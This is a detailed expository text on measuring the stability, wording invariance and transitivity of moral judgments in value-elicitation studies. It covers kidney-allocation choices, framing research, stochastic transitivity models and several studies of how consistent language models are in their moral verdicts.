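A person's score can fall below 1 even if their values haven't changed. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so models from two sessions would differ somewhat even for a benchmark responder with fixed weights and a realistic error rate. The trend over time is better evidence of a change in values, because this imprecision doesn't depend on the gap between sessions. Agreement fell as the gap grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

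Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 participants at the median on two scores, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their models. 147 participants were above the median on both scores and 153 were below it on both. To measure how many factors a participant used, they calculated the entropy of the weights, which is zero for someone who looks only at years of life gained and 2.08 (the natural logarithm of eight) for someone who relies equally on all eight features.

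Participants with stable answers started with relatively simple models and simplified them further, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Those whose answers and models were both unstable had the most complex models throughout. They answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable models, and they kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have judged each case separately, or answered more randomly.

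These two explanations are hard to separate because random answers also produce complex-looking models. A participant who answers sixty questions by tossing a coin will seem to give a little weight to many features, and the mix of weights will be different next time. The reported growth in model shift over the sessions does not help separate the explanations, because that score is a running total and can only rise.

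Prediction errors are a better clue. When the researchers trained models on each participant's own answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both scores than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points. Noise alone could explain either gap, since no model can predict random slips. But for the unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more errors the further ahead they predicted. Noise at a constant rate would not cause this increase, so at least some of these participants' views were probably drifting.

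### Which changes should count

Suppose two participants stop giving any weight to waiting time after the third session. One has concluded that years on the list depend too much on how early a doctor referred the patient. The other is tired of reading eight lines about each patient and now skips the line about waiting time. A researcher who wants to know their values should use the first person's later answers and the second person's earlier ones, but can't tell from the choices which person is which, because both make identical choices after the third session.

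Keswani and colleagues see the same ambiguity in the participants who simplified their models. Mental fatigue could explain the change, in which case an AI system should learn from the earlier answers, when people were still weighing everything. But people may instead have worked out what mattered to them as they went along, which would make the later answers better. The researchers consider this a basic limit of learning from choices and call for data on people's reasons. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to describe their strategy and rank the features, but an account given at the end cannot show why someone changed between the second session and the third.

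Whether a change persists is a poor substitute for knowing the reasons behind it, though a tempting one because researchers can measure it from choices alone. Someone may adopt a shortcut out of boredom and keep using it for the rest of the study, while a person who is still thinking may change their answer twice for good reasons. A change is legitimate if it happened because the person learned a relevant fact, met an argument they could not answer, or noticed that two of their judgments conflicted. Researchers can test for such causes in a group by using random assignment. If participants who read an argument about referral times then give less weight to waiting, and participants who spend as long reading something irrelevant do not, fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference. A bad argument could have the same effect, so someone still has to judge whether the argument is good.

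Researchers can show an individual participant two of their conflicting answers to the same item, without saying which came first, and ask which one they stand by and why. People don't always know why they changed, and some will invent a reason when asked. Even so, the question could help distinguish between the two participants who stopped counting waiting time, because the tired one might well start counting it again with only one case to consider.

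## Invariance to wording and order

Researchers can repeat an item word for word to test whether a person's answer stays the same over time, or reword it to test whether the answer depends on the patients or on the wording used to describe them.

### Measuring the effect of a rewrite

To test whether verdicts depend on wording, researchers write several versions of each item and keep only those that independent judges say don't differ in any way that could matter morally. Each participant then answers the item twice. The researchers randomize which version comes first and whether the second showing repeats its wording, then count how often the verdict changes when the wording is the same and when it is different.

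The identical repeats are necessary because an error rate of 0.10 already produces a flip rate of 18%, so a 20% change rate across paraphrases means little. The formula that separated changes of mind from slips works here too, if d is the flip rate for identical wording and D is the change rate across versions:

c = (D − d) / (1 − 2d) = (0.20 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.03

On these figures, the wording changed the participant's view on about 3% of items, not 20%. It would take roughly 3,000 pairs of answers of each kind just to show that 18% and 20% differ at all.

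Most experiments on people give each version of a question to a different group, so no one answers it twice. Random errors in people's answers then create a gap between the groups only by chance, and on average they shrink a true gap. With an error rate of 0.10, a true gap of 22 percentage points shows up as about 18. The drawback is that when people's answers shift in opposite directions, the shifts cancel out in the group comparison.

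*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) describes an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read about a sale to a stranger first and a sale to a friend last, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. The gap is 22 points, so the verdicts of at least 22% of people depend on the order. The share could be as high as 46% if the 12% who saw no difference when the stranger came first would all have seen one in the opposite order.

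### How far wording and order move people

The smallest rewording of a moral scenario changes only the question at the end. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people read 15 stories and rate, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each participant saw the same adjective in all 15 stories, and half of them saw "morally" before it. Average agreement ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". The adjective explained about 2% of the variance in ratings and the adverb less than 1%. For taboo and disgusting acts, where the differences were clearest, wording changed how strongly people agreed but did not move the average across the midpoint of the scale. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare studies that use different terms.

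*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that shifts in the strength of people's moral judgments pose a problem for moral philosophy even if their verdicts are fairly stable. These shifts are also a problem for anyone who turns ratings into weights, as the US transplant network did.

*It's not right but it's permitted* (2017) is more cautious about swapping terms. When 660 participants judged the same three sacrificial dilemmas using seven different terms, the differences between terms were subtle but large enough to matter for theory and method. The researchers also varied the legal status of the act, which affected judgments under every term, but most when the question was whether the act was impermissible. We would expect this if people take "permitted" partly in its legal sense, and someone who calls an act wrong but permitted need not be inconsistent.

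Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss has a larger effect. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless a health programme intervenes. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the description of the certain programme said that 200 people would be saved, 72% of participants chose it, but only 22% did when it said that 400 would die. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with this kind of framing and 49,564 participants. Where different groups saw the two frames, the average gap was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the gap to 0.22. If opinion is evenly divided overall, a gap of 0.50 corresponds to 39% support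 under one frame and 61% under the other, and a gap of 0.22 to 45% and 55%.

According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing effects have held up well in later research, unlike priming effects, in which barely noticeable cues supposedly influence people's judgments.

Order can matter more than the choice of adjective. O'Hara and colleagues included three trolley problems, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. Participants disapproved less of these acts when the first problem involved flipping a switch (an average rating of 3.73) than when it involved pushing a man in front of the train (4.90). Order explained about 8% of the variance in these ratings.

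Training in moral philosophy does not seem to reduce order effects much. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They then tried to eliminate these effects in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), for which they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch, in which a switch diverts a boxcar towards one person. Some also rated Push, in which the agent pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, and the rest rated Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into its path.

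Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, of whom there were only 99, the share who rated their two cases the same was 26% with Switch first and 56% with Switch second. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but the order effects were no smaller.

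Order effects may arise partly because people try to be consistent. Ratings of Push depended little on order, but ratings of Switch moved towards the rating the participant had just given Push. Someone who condemns the push and then reads about the switch may notice the similarity and condemn that too, though they might have approved of the switch if it had come first. A study that scores only how well answers fit together within a session would give this person a higher consistency score.

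Participants' answers to the disease problem also shifted towards their previous answers, so the clearest estimate of the framing effect uses only the first such problem each participant saw. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the wording gave the number of deaths, and 32% when it gave the number of people saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a later preregistered experiment on five framing effects, with results somewhat more favorable to philosophers. Both philosophers and laypeople were susceptible to framing overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In individual scenarios, framing outcomes as gains or losses clearly affected both groups. Changing whether a question ended with five swimmers "being saved" or a fisherman "being killed" clearly affected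 only the laypeople.

### Unreliable, or mostly steady?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote both O'Hara and colleagues' study and the meta-analysis, argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, because conflicting verdicts cannot both be right. He also argues that people should not rely on such intuitions without supporting arguments.

Demaree-Cotton accepts much of this but asks how often a frame changes someone's verdict. For each effect in earlier experiments, Demaree-Cotton subtracted the percentage who gave a verdict under one frame from the percentage who gave it under the other, and treated everyone else as unaffected. On average, 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, with a range from 60% to 96%. The average leaves out comparisons that showed no significant effect, so it probably understates how steady judgments are. Most of the scenarios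 were also strange and difficult, and Demaree-Cotton expects weaker effects on everyday questions about which people have firm opinions, though this still needs testing.

Subtracting one group's percentage from the other's makes people look too consistent, because it gives only the smallest share who could have changed their verdict. McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between two groups is not the probability that a random person's verdict depends on the frame. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four types of framing effect by comparing each person's answers across framings. They concluded that the results strengthened the case that moral judgments are unreliable.

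A verdict that changes with the frame is wrong under only one of the two frames. So if 20% of verdicts change and both frames are equally common, framing guarantees errors in only 10% of answers.

Framing shifts a whole sample's answers in one direction, so it is a more serious problem for a value-elicitation study than random errors, which would be tolerable at a rate of 10%. A larger sample does not reduce this bias if everyone reads the same wording. If each version goes to a random half of the participants, the group's average no longer depends on one researcher's choice of phrase. An individual's answer may still depend on the wording, which is a reason not to build a profile of someone's values from a single wording of each item.

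### Who decides that two versions are equivalent

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the versions don't differ in any way that matters, which critics have challenged even for the disease problem. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to take the certain programme in the first case and gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then have appeared when a problem came second, because its wording was the same, but answers moved towards those for the opposite frame. They add that experts on framing presumably knew that the numbers were exact. Writing "exactly 200" in the problem would rule out Mandel's explanation, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that there could be some other rational one.

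Other rewordings are harder to defend as morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton's collection includes a dilemma in which shooting one captive would save the others. When the text said "Jim" instead of "you", the share of non-philosophers who thought the shooting was obligatory rose from 19% to 53%, while among philosophers it fell from 36% to 9%. In a sample with equal numbers of each group, the share would have risen only from about 28% to 31%, which looks like almost perfect invariance. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change is morally irrelevant, since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. The effect may also not be real, because Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign of a similar one in either group.

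Readers of Horvath and Wiegmann had a similar dispute over the "saved" and "killed" endings. One commenter suggested that "killed" hints at an intention to kill. Wiegmann answered that the agent's intentions should not affect whether the act is the right one. The commenter replied that acts people describe as killings are usually worse, so people who react to the word are responding to something morally relevant, even if they are mistaken in this case.

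Researchers who write the items are badly placed to decide alone whether two versions are morally equivalent. McDonald and colleagues required both frames to have the same expected value, and two team members had to agree on each study they included. This catches arithmetic errors, but someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die won't consider the two equivalent just because the number of deaths is the same. An outside panel is better if its members hold different moral views and don't know how participants answered. A small panel can still miss a lot of disagreement. If ten judges all call two versions equivalent, as many as 26% of the people they represent could disagree (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

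After the main test, researchers can also show each participant both versions side by side and ask whether the difference should affect the answer. Participants who say no but gave different verdicts have been inconsistent by their own standard. Some people will say the difference matters just to excuse a changed answer, so researchers should also ask about pairs where the answer stayed the same and compare how often people say the difference matters in each case.

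### Why two studies of language models disagree

Two 2026 studies reached very different conclusions about how consistent language models are. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78%. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that models gave the same verdict on 90–100% of paraphrase pairs.

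Nokhiz and colleagues tested three small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on four scenarios. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which focuses on the agent's character. They say the three prompts for each theory differ only in surface phrasing.

The prompts differ in more than that. In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says that he is at the grocery store. In one deontological prompt, the model reads that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and is asked whether this is morally correct. In another, it reads that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and is asked the same question. The two prompts contain arguments for opposite sides and questions about different acts, so a model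 that approved of the lie and disapproved of telling the truth would be consistent.

The scoring was also unusually sensitive. AI agents and human annotators translated each free-text response into statements of modal logic, which can express what is necessary, possible or obligatory, and the researchers looked for conflicts between the statements. In one response from their worked example, the dementia scenario, the right answer depends on motivations and consequences. In the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers counted the pair as inconsistent because these are not the same thing, though many readers would see two ways of saying "it depends". Long responses also create many chances for a false alarm. These two produced six and five statements, which can be paired in 30 ways. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of wrongly showing a conflict, about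 26% of such response pairs would look contradictory.

The 78% comes from this scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs of responses conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. Nokhiz and colleagues did not measure how often a model's responses conflict when the prompt stays exactly the same, so some of the 19 conflicts may not be due to wording.

Madur tested five much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each with its reasoning mode on and off (or nearly off), and scored only a binary verdict. No model changed its verdict on more than one of the ten paraphrase pairs in either mode. Madur also ran every prompt three times and found that the verdict varied on between 0 and 7 of the study's 100 scenarios. Whenever the verdict varies across three runs, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so 7 scenarios in 100 correspond to a flip rate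 of 4.7%. One changed pair in ten is therefore no evidence that wording mattered. Ten pairs are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect, since even zero changes would be compatible with a true change rate of up to 26%. No independent panel checked the items, and the models' training data probably included some of the study's classic dilemmas.

Because the two studies used different models, items and scoring, their results cannot show how much each difference contributed. There is some evidence within each study, however. In Nokhiz and colleagues' deontological prompts, the same models and scoring method produced conflicts in 7 of 9 pairs about the lie and in none of 9 about a library budget, so the choice of items alone can make a large difference. When Madur turned on reasoning mode, the model's verdict changed on 1–9% of scenarios, but the main ethical framework it named changed on 9–19%,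 so a study that scores explanations will tend to find more inconsistency than one that scores verdicts. Giving both sets of items to the same models, and scoring the answers both ways, would separate the three causes.

### Pairs that should change the answer

Researchers can get a high invariance score by writing paraphrases that barely differ. Changing "the patient has waited five years" to "the patient has been waiting for five years", for example, tests little more than a verbatim repeat would. To guard against this, researchers can plan several kinds of rewrite, such as changing the sentence structure, reordering the facts, and replacing frequencies with percentages, and report the change rate for each.

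Varying the wording does not reveal that a participant is following a single salient cue, such as who has waited longer, if every version keeps that cue. It also does not reveal that a language model is reacting to the word "lie", regardless of who is lying or why, if every version contains that word.

The counter-test uses contrast pairs, which are two items that look almost the same but differ in something that should change the verdict. For example, Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant in one item and 2 years in the other, while Patient B would gain 10 years in both, and the patients are otherwise alike. A good judge changes the answer between these items but keeps it across paraphrases. Subtracting the change rate on paraphrases from the change rate on contrast pairs gives a score that is higher for responders who do both. The table shows the scores four benchmark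 responders would get if the contrast pairs altered each of eight features equally often.

| Responder | Changes on paraphrases | Changes on contrast pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always picks the patient on the left, with sides fixed | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always picks whoever has waited longer | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5 points |
| Weighs all eight features, with an error rate of 0.10 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

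The careful participant ranks third when only paraphrases are scored, but first by a wide margin when contrast pairs are included. If their view changes on every contrast pair and on no paraphrase, their expected difference is (1 − 2e)², where e is their error rate. Even a careful person with a realistic error rate will therefore fall well short of 100 points.

Contrast pairs assume that the difference between the two cases matters morally. A utilitarian who rates Push and Switch the same, for example, has not overlooked anything. Tests that vary personal details make the opposite assumption, that the details don't matter. Madur changed features such as race, religion, age and criminal history, and counted any change of verdict as inconsistency. This is reasonable for race, but some people think that age or past violence should count when a hospital allocates a kidney.

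Researchers can avoid imposing their own view of which features should matter by first asking each participant, then building that person's contrast pairs from the features they name. A participant who says that years of life gained matter most, but gives the same answer whether Patient A gains 20 years or 2, has probably not read the item.

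## Transitivity: whether pairwise choices form a ranking

A participant can pass every test of invariance and still make choices that no ranking matches. Suppose someone gives the kidney to Patient A over Patient B, to B over Patient C, and to C over A, every time and whatever the wording. These choices form a cycle, so they violate transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C as well.

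Cycles are a problem for anyone who wants a priority score, because scores always form a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model gives every patient a score, so it will produce a transitive ranking from any answers at all, including cyclical ones. In the kidney studies, most items paired two new random patients, so the answers hardly ever covered all three pairs in a trio, and a cycle had almost no chance to show up. To test transitivity, researchers have to pick a small set of options and ask about every pair. (Economists' revealed-preference tests look for related cycles in how people divide a budget.)

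### Counting cycles

A participant can answer three pairs in eight ways. Six of these match a ranking and two are cycles. Now take someone who ranks the patients A, B, C and has the same error rate, e, on every pair. They produce the cycle above if they slip only on the pair A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)². They produce the opposite cycle if they slip on both of the other pairs and get A and C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together,

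P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 0.10, this person produces a cycle 9% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair does so 25% of the time. The cycle rate is exactly half the flip rate, so for people with a true ranking and a uniform error rate, counting cycles in trios gives no information beyond what repeated items provide.

Larger sets of options can contain longer cycles, but researchers only need to check every trio. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then the answer on A and C completes a cycle of three whichever way it goes. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states the general result, that a complete set of comparisons is transitive if and only if every trio in it is. The number of cyclical trios is also easy to compute. In a transitive trio, exactly one option beats both of the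 others, so if option i wins w_i of its comparisons,

cyclical trios = all trios − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

The test becomes much harder to pass as the number of options grows. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that seven options allow 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers, of which only 5,040 are transitive. The table compares someone who answers by tossing a coin with someone who has a true ranking and an error rate of 0.10, when each answers every pair once.

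| Options | Pairs | Trios | Coin-tosser gives a transitive set | Person with a ranking gives a transitive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 91% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 12% | 55% |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 0.24% | 22% |

Passing with three options is almost no evidence of care, because someone tossing a coin passes nearly as often as a careful person. With seven options, the careful person is about 90 times as likely to pass as the coin-tosser, but still fails 78% of the time.

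### Why the number of cycles misleads

Most people will fail a large test, but counting their cycles is a flawed way to compare their consistency, because one slip can create many cycles or none. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) show this in *Transitivity of Preferences* by taking the numbers 0 to 101 in order and reversing a single pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100. In general, reversing two options that are k places apart creates k − 1 cycles. In a set of seven patients, one slip can create anything from no cycles, if the two patients are neighbours in the ranking, to five, if they are the best and the worst.

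The number of cycles also depends on which choices are close. Suppose someone has an error rate of 0.20 on A against B and on B against C, but only 0.02 on A against C, which are further apart. Their flip rate averages 23% across the three pairs, but they produce a cycle only 5% of the time. So a study with well-spaced options can report few cycles even when participants' answers are quite unstable.

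### Three models of a noisy ranking

Researchers who want to test for a ranking behind the noise ask about each pair many times and work with choice probabilities. Write P(A, B) for the probability that a person picks A over B. The weak utility model says that the person has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. This is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½

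A strict version requires the person to follow the ranking at least nine times in ten.

The random utility model drops the assumption of a single ranking. The person may hold several and draw on a different one each time, so P(A, B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. This implies a condition known as the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

Any single ranking scores 1 for each comparison it agrees with and 0 for the others. If it puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so adding the first two scores and subtracting the third gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every other ranking gives 1 or less, so no mixture of rankings can average more than 1. Checking this inequality for every trio is a complete test with up to five options. With seven, researchers have to check whether the choice probabilities are a weighted average of the 5,040 possible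 rankings.

Suppose a participant ranks three patients by years of life gained (A, B, C), by dependents (B, C, A) or by waiting time (C, A, B), using each criterion equally often. They will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. This looks like a cycle, although they follow a ranking on every occasion. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same paradox in 1785 in majority voting, where the different rankings come from different voters. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate it with an academic who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but starts from a different building each day.

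Here is how seven kinds of responder would do if researchers knew their exact choice probabilities.

| Responder | Weak utility | Strict version | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C; error rate 0.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ranks A, B, C; error rate 0.20 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Tosses a coin | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Switches between three considerations, as above | Fail | Fail | Pass |
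| Ranks A, B, C; error rate 0.25 on A against C and 0.05 on the rest | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Switches equally between two opposite cycles and one ranking | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Has a steady cycle; error rate 0.10 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The coin-tosser passes because the weak model requires only "at least half" and random utility allows all rankings to be equally likely. Regenwetter and colleagues had 18 students choose between gambles in three sets of five, with 20 choices for every pair. One student's choices in one set contained 49 cyclical trios, close to the 50 that coin tosses would produce on average, yet they fitted the random utility model perfectly, so the student may have had many rankings or none.

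Sampling error can also produce cycles, especially when majorities are near 50%. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices by eight people he had selected because they seemed prone to them. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data, only one of the eight departed significantly from random utility. In their own experiment, 2 of the 54 sets of choices did, which is about as many as chance would produce. Both sets came from the same student.

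Indices that aren't based on a formal model can seriously misjudge whether people's choices are transitive. A brain-imaging study used such an index to classify 18 of 30 people as intransitive from their choices between gambles. *Commentary: “Neural signatures of intransitive preferences”* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) compared formal models on the same choices. Models that allow intransitivity best described only 7 people, transitive models best described 14, and the evidence for the other 9 was too weak to decide.

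### Twenty-eight people and seven moral principles

Most of this research uses gambles, but Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested the three models on moral choices in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. The options were violations of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. All 28 participants' choices were compatible with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. The strict utility model performed poorly, and a Bayesian comparison favoured the random utility model.

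So these results show no sign that ordinary moral judgments form cycles. But they are weaker evidence about whether each person has a ranking, since someone choosing by coin toss would also pass the two lenient models and fail the strict one. Agreement between people is better evidence. According to Wasson and colleagues, most of the 28 people ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, and random choices wouldn't produce that agreement. Some of the agreement may come from the examples, though. In the similar set of short scenarios that Wasson and colleagues used, the physical-care violations were always more severe than the loyalty violations, according to earlier ratings from the public.

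The sample is also small, so even if all 28 participants had transitive views, up to 10% of the population they represent might not (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For a value-elicitation study, the most useful finding may be that the strict model failed, because people depart from any single ranking too often for researchers to infer their ranking from one answer per pair.

### Telling a true cycle from a slip

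Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that tests based on choice probabilities can reject transitive preferences and accept intransitive ones. Weak stochastic transitivity rejects the person who switches between three rankings, although each ranking is transitive. Both lenient models accept the person who switches between opposite cycles, although that person has intransitive preferences two thirds of the time. The same errors occur in a group whose members each hold one of these patterns.

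Birnbaum's alternative is to ask about all three pairs twice and see whether the whole pattern repeats. Someone with a ranking and an error rate of 0.10 gives the same cycle both times with probability 0.081² + 0.009², or 0.7%. Someone with a true cycle and the same error rate gives that cycle both times with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. Asking twice therefore separates the two people far better than asking once, when the person with a ranking gives a cycle 9% of the time.

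The true-and-error model turns this into an estimate for a group. It assigns a share p_k of the participants to each of the eight possible true patterns and gives each pair its own error rate. If errors turn true pattern k into a particular cycle with probability q_k, then

P(that cycle both times) = Σ p_k × q_k²

Each of the 64 combinations of a first and a second pattern has an equation of this kind. Researchers find the shares and error rates that best reproduce all 64 counts, then fit the model again with the shares of both cycles set to zero. If the fit becomes much worse, some participants probably have true cycles.

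Birnbaum applied the model to data from 100 people who had judged 11 trios of gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to produce cycles. On one trio, 26 people gave the same cycle twice, and the model estimated that 51% held it as their true preference. On two others, the estimates were 34% and 38%. Stable cycles therefore exist, at least for gambles designed to produce them. They mostly ran in the opposite direction from the one Butler and Pogrebna had predicted.

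The 51% is less certain than the other two figures. Participants ranked the three gambles between the two rounds of choices. For those gambles, 33 people made cyclic choices before the ranking task but not after it, while only 13 did the reverse. Under the model's assumption that true preferences do not change, these numbers should be equal. Writing down a ranking may have led some people to notice and resolve the conflict. A study of moral reflection could deliberately use the same sequence, with a control group that answers twice without ranking in between.

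Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times instead. People tend to answer slowly when they are close to indifferent, and they also make most of their errors then, so errors tend to be slow. Suppose a participant picks C over A on 12 of 20 occasions. If the choices of C are at least as common as the choices of A at every cutoff (among answers given within two seconds, within three seconds, and so on), the method concludes that the person really prefers C. If A leads among the fastest answers, the majority for C might be noise, and the method draws no conclusion. In symbols, it requires for every time t that

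P(C, A) × F_C(t) ≥ P(A, C) × F_A(t)

where F_C(t) is the share of the C choices that took no longer than t, and F_A(t) the same for A. When the condition holds on every pair around a cycle, and strictly on at least one, slips cannot explain the cycle, provided that stronger preferences do produce faster answers.

The method found such cycles in two data sets on gambles. Among the loops of options where it could determine the preference in every pair, an average of 19% were intransitive in one data set and 14% in the other. The second data set came from the brain-imaging study that Brown and colleagues had reanalysed, and the two methods may disagree about individuals. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give participant 27 as an example of a genuine cycle. In the model comparison by Brown and colleagues, shifting transitive rankings best described a participant 27, who is the same person if both papers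 kept the original numbering.

Kidney choices seem to meet the assumption that errors are slow, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. But participants spend much of the time reading about the patients, so response time is a poor guide to the strength of a preference. The method also needs many answers per pair, and people will remember a moral dilemma long before they have seen it twenty times. Birnbaum's design needs only two presentations of each pair, so it suits a value-elicitation study better, as long as there are enough participants to estimate the shares.

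### Five language models and the trouble with averages

Wasson and colleagues gave the seven-principle test to five language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model chose the morally worse of two situations, such as a woman swerving to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife raising money for the rival team. The researchers used six blocks of situations, ranging from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. Across the five models, this produced 60 sets of 21 choices.

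Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak utility model, 8 the strict version and 13 the random utility model. GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight strict passes. Only about one random pattern in 400 would pass the weak test, so the models were clearly not choosing at random. But a ranking could come from the order of presentation rather than from moral principles. If the researchers arrange the situations in every pair according to one fixed order of principles, a responder who always picks the first situation will pass all three tests, and swapping the situations will exactly reverse the ranking.

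Swapping the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. A single exchange of neighbours in the ranking counted as a change, so this figure doesn't show how large the changes were, but some were large. In one block, the model Grok ranked the violation of physical care first with one order and second to last with the other.

The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do before looking for a ranking. On the averages, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility tests. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, much as most of the human participants had. These rankings matched none of the individual sets, and Gemini passed the random utility test on its averages but on none of its 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

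Averaging can create a ranking from choices that form cycles. For example, in one set a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.90, but A over C with probability only 0.10, which is a cycle. In another set, the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.95, which is the opposite cycle. The averages are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.525, which fit the ranking A, B, C. Under the weak model, averaging can also combine sets that each fit a ranking into one that doesn't. Under random utility, averaging can remove a violation but can't create one, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. Studies of people face the same risk whenever they pool answers across items or participants before testing.

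An averaged ranking can still reflect a judge's views even if it appears in no single set. Suppose a judge slightly favours A over B but is also strongly drawn to whichever option comes first. This judge picks A 90% of the time when A is first and 30% when it is second. The average of 60% is the better guide to the judge's view of A and B, which is why researchers average over presentation orders. To test whether a ranking is an artifact of averaging, they could derive it from half of the severity blocks and check whether it predicts choices in the other half poorly, as an artifact should.

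The researchers had to switch reasoning off because they read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, the first piece of text that the model would produce. Current systems that reason before answering may do better or worse. Madur's finding that reasoning mode changed the verdict on only 1–9% of scenarios suggests a modest effect, but that study used different models, and many of its questions were easier than a choice between two similar wrongs.

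### Crude rules without cycles, careful rules with them

A benchmark responder who always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer never produces a cycle, and neither does anyone else who decides by a single number. A more thoughtful rule can produce one. Suppose a participant gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life, but goes by waiting time when the gap is five years or less because they consider a gap that small too uncertain to matter.

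| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 5 |

The participant chooses B over A and C over B because of waiting time, but A over C because of years of life. These choices follow the participant's rule without error, and the participant would make them again every time. Each is easy to defend, because nobody can predict a patient's survival to within a few years. But the rule cannot rank the three patients for a waiting list, and most people who saw the choices side by side would probably want to revise something. A reflection study should count that revision as progress, even though a participant who relied on waiting time alone would have scored perfectly on transitivity from the start.

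Some philosophers deny that a cycle needs revising. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that "better than" is not transitive, using sequences like this one. A hundred years of pain slightly milder than torture seems worse than a year of torture. Pain that is milder again but lasts a hundred times longer seems worse still. After enough steps, the pain is no more than a mild headache that lasts for an immense time, and many people would not call that worse than a year of torture. Temkin suggests that the considerations relevant to comparing two outcomes may depend on which two they are, so that duration decides between neighbours in the sequence but not between the first and the last.

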